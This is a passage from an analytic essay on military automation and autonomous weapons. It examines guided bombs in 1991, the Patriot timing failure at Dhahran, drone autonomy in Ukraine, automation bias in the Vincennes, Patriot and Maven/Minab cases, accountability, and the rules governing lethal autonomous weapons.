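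Texas Instruments had advertised its newest laser guidance kit with the phrase "one target, one bomb." In a sample of 20 targets, the GAO found that each had received at least two of these bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. The slogan therefore didn't describe how the bombs were used in the war, but these figures don't quite prove that one bomb was not enough. Commanders often had no reliable report of the damage until after several strikes, so some of the later bombs may have fallen on targets that the first had already destroyed. The GAO accepted that small targets needed clearly fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones. Better guidance thus reduced the bombing needed for a bridge or a bunker, which is evidence against Chapman on this point.

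Finding targets was harder. Clouds, smoke, dust and humidity interfered with the sensors, and pilots flying at safer altitudes could not always tell what they were attacking. The long hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills. The CIA concluded that more than 70 percent of the tanks in three Republican Guard divisions were intact when the ground war began. Assault Breaker had been meant to deal with moving and hidden targets like these.

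*GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked the unclassified summary of the GAO's findings, published in 1996, for giving the impression that precision weapons did no better than older and cheaper ones. The objection has some merit, because intelligence analysts had assessed damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the GAO's data, and many targets had received both guided and unguided bombs. Failing to find a difference between two weapons in such data is weak evidence that there was none. The same weakness affects the Pentagon's earlier boasts.

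This war was mostly a success for bombs that people aimed, though the Stanford students who used Chapman's work called it a success for autonomous weapons. Bombs did not need to recognize targets such as tanks to be accurate. Watts notes that laser-guided bombs had achieved hit rates near 50 percent as early as 1968, and by 2007 he considered the problem of accuracy largely solved for most targets.

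### The Patriot at Dhahran

The best-documented software failure of the war involved the Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. The GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

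When the radar first detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where it would be a moment later. The system then checked only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If nothing appeared, the system did not engage.

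The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To make its prediction, the computer had to convert the count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut it short to fit registers that held only 24 binary digits. This caused an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which added up to 0.0034 seconds after an hour (36,000 ticks) and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours (3.6 million ticks).

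A third of a second matters a great deal when the target is a ballistic missile. The GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 meters per second, so the range gate had moved by 687 meters:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width, enough for the system to lose its target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

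A partial repair to the code also helped to cause the failure. The computer compared two times, and if both had contained the same rounding error, the errors would almost have canceled out. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that programmers had corrected the conversion in some parts of the code and not in others, so the errors no longer canceled.

The Army had two weeks' warning from Israeli data, received on February 11, which showed that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials released a correction on February 16, but they assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for that long and did not calculate when it would fail. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure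 Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Army documents show that a tape with the new software reached Saudi Arabia on February 24. The GAO found that it reached Dhahran on February 26, a day too late.

This case fits Chapman's general concern about soldiers at the mercy of complicated machines well. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying more than twice as fast as its original targets. Software that passes every test its makers think of can still fail when someone uses it differently. The people responsible also could not easily see the fault, because American commanders had refused to attach data recorders, fearing that the recorders would shut the system down.

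But the Dhahran failure is poor evidence about artificial intelligence. The error was in ordinary arithmetic, and programmers could fix it within days of learning about it. A single failure also can't establish a failure rate for the Patriot or for weapons software in general. The computer searched for the Scud in the wrong place rather than misidentifying it, and a human gunner could not have hit a missile at that speed without a computer.

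### Drones in Ukraine and the limits that have gone

The war in Ukraine has tested machine guidance on a far larger scale. Many of its drones are small and cheap, and an operator steers them into the target using their cameras. Jamming or low ground can cut the radio link in the last few hundred meters, so engineers have added software that takes over at the end. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps it in view and steers toward it. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that such autonomy raised the share of successful attacks from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. A unit that had needed eight or nine drones for a target might need one or two. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial. They support half of Chapman's argument about firepower,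 since unreliable guidance did make units use more weapons, but better automation reduced the number needed.

In these attacks a person still picks the target, and software guides the weapon to it. Jamming gives both sides a reason to automate more, but it has also led to drones that trail a thin optical cable, which keeps the operator in control to the end. Weapons that depend on satellite signals have become much less reliable, which tests on a range without jamming would not have predicted. The defense analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of Excalibur, an American guided shell, had fallen in Ukraine from about 70 percent to 6 percent within weeks as Russian forces adapted.

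Some weapons do choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, flies over an area and dives on any enemy radar that transmits, much like the BRAVE 3000 drone that Warner had thought practical. It is harder to establish that a machine has visually identified a vehicle or soldier and attacked without an operator. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops in 2020, and that the drone was programmed to be able to attack without a data link. The panel did not show that any particular drone was in that mode when it struck. Another claim comes from a manufacturer, the Ukrainian company Saker, which said in 2023 that its drones had made autonomous attacks on a small scale.

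Several limits that Chapman took for granted no longer apply. The Pilot's Associate ran at a sixth of the necessary speed, whereas a small drone can now analyze video as it flies. Software can now tell a tank from a truck in a clear picture, which Arnone's munitions could not do. It learns this from examples, so nobody has to extract thousands of rules from an expert. Perlis's maxim that good AI automates only "what we know how to do" therefore no longer holds. The idea of an electronic assistant for pilots has also come back. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) describes AlphaMosaic, AI battle management software already demonstrated on the F-15EX fighter, as a new attempt at the Pilot's Associate.

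Enemies can still deceive. In 2022 Ukrainian crews built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Russian drone operators who saw them on video called in cruise missiles, so people make this kind of mistake too. A machine that has learned what tanks look like may have trouble recognizing them when their appearance changes. By 2024 some Russian tanks looked more like barns from above because their crews had covered them with metal sheds to protect against drones.

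## Whether human judgment gave way to machines

Chapman's remaining claims were about confused soldiers reduced to bystanders or casualties, crews who kill from far away, and the question of who is accountable for a death.

Taken literally, the claim about bystanders has held up poorly. In Ukraine, thousands of soldiers now work with drones, and infantry still hold the ground, though drones kill and wound a great many of them. A better test is whether the people responsible for decisions still make them. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users missed it about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students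 working without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 percent followed it, although their other instruments showed that it was wrong. Officers in a war may behave differently from students in a laboratory, but three military disasters show what the same problem can look like in the field, although one of them was close to the opposite problem.

### The *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

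Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons control system, had tracked the aircraft correctly. The aircraft was climbing steadily along a commercial route, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. Yet crew members had reported it descending toward the ship and gaining speed, and one had announced a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought that stress had led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. He concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

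Rogers gave the order and the computer tracked the aircraft correctly, although the Stanford students who used Chapman's work counted the incident as the failure of an autonomous weapon. The equipment did make the mistake easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as digits on a small display and work out whether it was rising. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his receiver set to that spot after the airliner had moved on. The crew therefore trusted one reading too much and ignored better ones. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, which had no Aegis, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. That supports Chapman's claim about confusion, since the crew with the most advanced system in the fleet understood the situation less well.

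### The Patriots of 2003

In the Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies a target and recommends an engagement, which an operator must approve. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have threatened the battery itself. The criteria for that category were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery lacked communications that would have shown it more of the air traffic. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system, and had covered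 generic threats more than false alarms.

Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre explains in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready. People had the authority to stop the launch, but nobody had knowingly ordered it.

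A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In the Iraq war, by contrast, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged. At that ratio, trusting even good software is dangerous. If it recognized every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would still raise about four false alarms for each real missile, and an operator who approved every recommendation would be wrong four times out of five.

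The Patriots also engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, apparently with success, and a crew that stopped to investigate each alarm might have failed to protect some of those areas. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, wanted fewer rote drills and more practice in recognizing when the system was wrong, but did not propose giving up automation. People can spot such errors under pressure, as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did in 1983 when he correctly dismissed a computer warning of five American nuclear missiles, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more.

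### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is a modern battle management system. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it combines satellite imagery, radar and other intelligence, and lets officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest and rank targets and recommend munitions, and it uses Anthropic's language model Claude to search and summarize documents.

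*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, and analysts had chosen many of the targets before the war, so 86 seconds is not the time one person had to check a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*).

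On that first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to KEYT, an American television station.

The first detailed explanations of the strike pointed to people and old records. Defense One (2026), citing the Pentagon's preliminary findings, reported that the school building had once been part of the neighboring military base and was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the tool was not linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected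 the entry. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti argued that AI could have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images might have revealed the school.

In later accounts, the software played a larger part. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review had listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. The headline goes further than the reported findings, which did not blame AI alone. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,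 Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Maven took the site from an old database and a reviewer approved it because Maven had listed it, the intelligence was out of date and the reviewer relied too much on the machine. Palantir could still be right that the program worked as designed. A human order would not rule out automation bias, because the bias affects the person who gives the order.

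The evidence that would settle the matter is not public. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the report had been delayed since then because failures going back years had to be examined. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding back a nearly finished report until after the elections of November 3. The Pentagon had not released it by November 26. A useful report would include Maven's logs, to show whether the program proposed the school as a target, what the reviewers saw and how long they looked at it. It would also give the share of Maven's other suggestions that reviewers rejected. If they rejected almost none, either the suggestions were extraordinarily good or the reviewers were not really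 checking them. The Decoder notes that it is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. One said he had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, and the officers put the program's error rate at about 10 percent. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that its analysts had to verify targets independently.

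Central Command has since tightened its procedures and added more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compares each target with public maps might well have identified the school. But a second program can also give reviewers another reason to be less careful. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterward, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

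### Killing from a distance

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s help separate the effect of distance from the effect of ignorance, which Chapman's evidence from high-altitude bombing could not do. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. With the victim in another room, 65 percent continued to the maximum shock. When they could also hear his protests through the wall, 62.5 percent did. The figure fell to 40 percent when he sat in the same room, and to 30 percent when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. Being near the victim therefore reduced obedience much more than just knowing more about his suffering did.

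Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested distance more directly in 2017 by asking people to put ladybugs into what they believed was a killing machine. People who operated the machine over a video link tried to kill more ladybugs than people in the same room as it. This supports Chapman, though ladybugs are a poor substitute for people and the participants were not under fire.

Evidence from war is harder to interpret. Lewis studied American air strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 and found that drone strikes were ten times as likely as strikes by manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. He suggested better training for drone crews. The comparison could not show that distance caused the difference, because drones and manned aircraft often had different missions. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada watched an Afghan convoy on video for hours before helicopters attacked it, killing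 as many as 23 civilians. The Army's investigator blamed the crew's inaccurate reporting, which had played down signs that children were present. Despite the long observation, the crew saw what they expected to see, much like the crew of the *Vincennes*.

Drone crews suffer from what they see, which surprised many people because the crews go home at the end of a shift. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 American drone operators in 2014 and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms severe enough for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was below the 10 to 18 percent usually reported for troops returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in 2013 and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for age and other differences.

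These findings count against the idea that a screen makes killing feel like a game. They are weaker evidence about restraint, since a person can fire too readily and suffer for it later. No military has published the kind of comparison needed to test Chapman's claim properly. Researchers would need to compare remote crews with crews on the spot who had the same kind of target, the same rules and equally good information, and then have independent investigators count the dead.

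### Who is answerable

One reply to Chapman's point about punishment is that people are still responsible for how they use a machine. Crootof (2026), a law professor, argued this after the Minab strike, holding the Pentagon responsible and not AI. She compared it with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015 an American aircraft killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and in 2021 a strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake."

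The Pentagon disciplined 16 people for the attack on the medical facility, but none faced criminal charges. It disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike. Rogers later received a medal for his service as captain of the *Vincennes*, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. People made all of these decisions, so the lack of punishment that troubled Chapman can occur without an autonomous weapon. This weakens his claim that such a machine would be something new, but it also weakens the reply, because people who can be held responsible often escape punishment.

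Autonomous weapons could make it easier to escape responsibility. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that a commander could often say he had not foreseen what the weapon would do, and that American law protects military contractors from many lawsuits. Palantir leaves responsibility for decisions to the armed forces that use its software, according to MyJoyOnline. Poor records add to the problem, because a court cannot decide how far an officer should have trusted a program if nobody can establish that he used one. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an American military spokesperson claimed that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes.

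The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued instead that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can wait for proof that a person is hostile instead of shooting first. Arkin cited an Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported having mistreated civilians. He also cited the *Vincennes* as an example of people making information fit what they expected. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he proposed an "ethical governor," software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the commander's rules, and block any that broke them.

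Such a governor depends on accurate information. At Minab the database listed a military site, so a program that followed the rules perfectly would probably have approved the attack. Fear does not appear to have contributed to that error. Machines may also misidentify objects. According to Pentagon figures from 2024 quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Those figures are old for AI, and later software may do better.

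Researchers could test Arkin's claim by putting machines and soldiers through the same realistic exercises, with civilians, surrendering enemies and deception, and counting the unlawful shots. If the machines did much better, refusing to use them would lead to more deaths. But no exercise could settle Chapman's moral objection, or show whether a person who is about to be killed is owed a decision by another person.

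### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, although Defense One wrote in March 2026 that Pentagon policy still had humans select all targets. A congressional briefing reprinted by the Connecticut Debate Association (2025) states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

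Congress has since required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of these weapons. Hegseth's promise of an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 added to the pressure for speed, but a strategy does not by itself change the directive.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) recounts. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. The group's drafts would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the others, for instance by limiting what they target and where and how long they operate. The group works by consensus, so a single government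 can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, and large majorities have called for progress, but its resolutions are not binding. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026.

Such a treaty would not have covered two of the three disasters, because neither involved an autonomous weapon. Rogers ordered the attack on the airliner, and Maven recommends targets for people to approve. The Patriot's automatic mode is closer to what the diplomats have in mind, but the American directive exempts many such defensive systems from senior review as long as an operator can intervene, as operators could in the battery that shot down White's Hornet.
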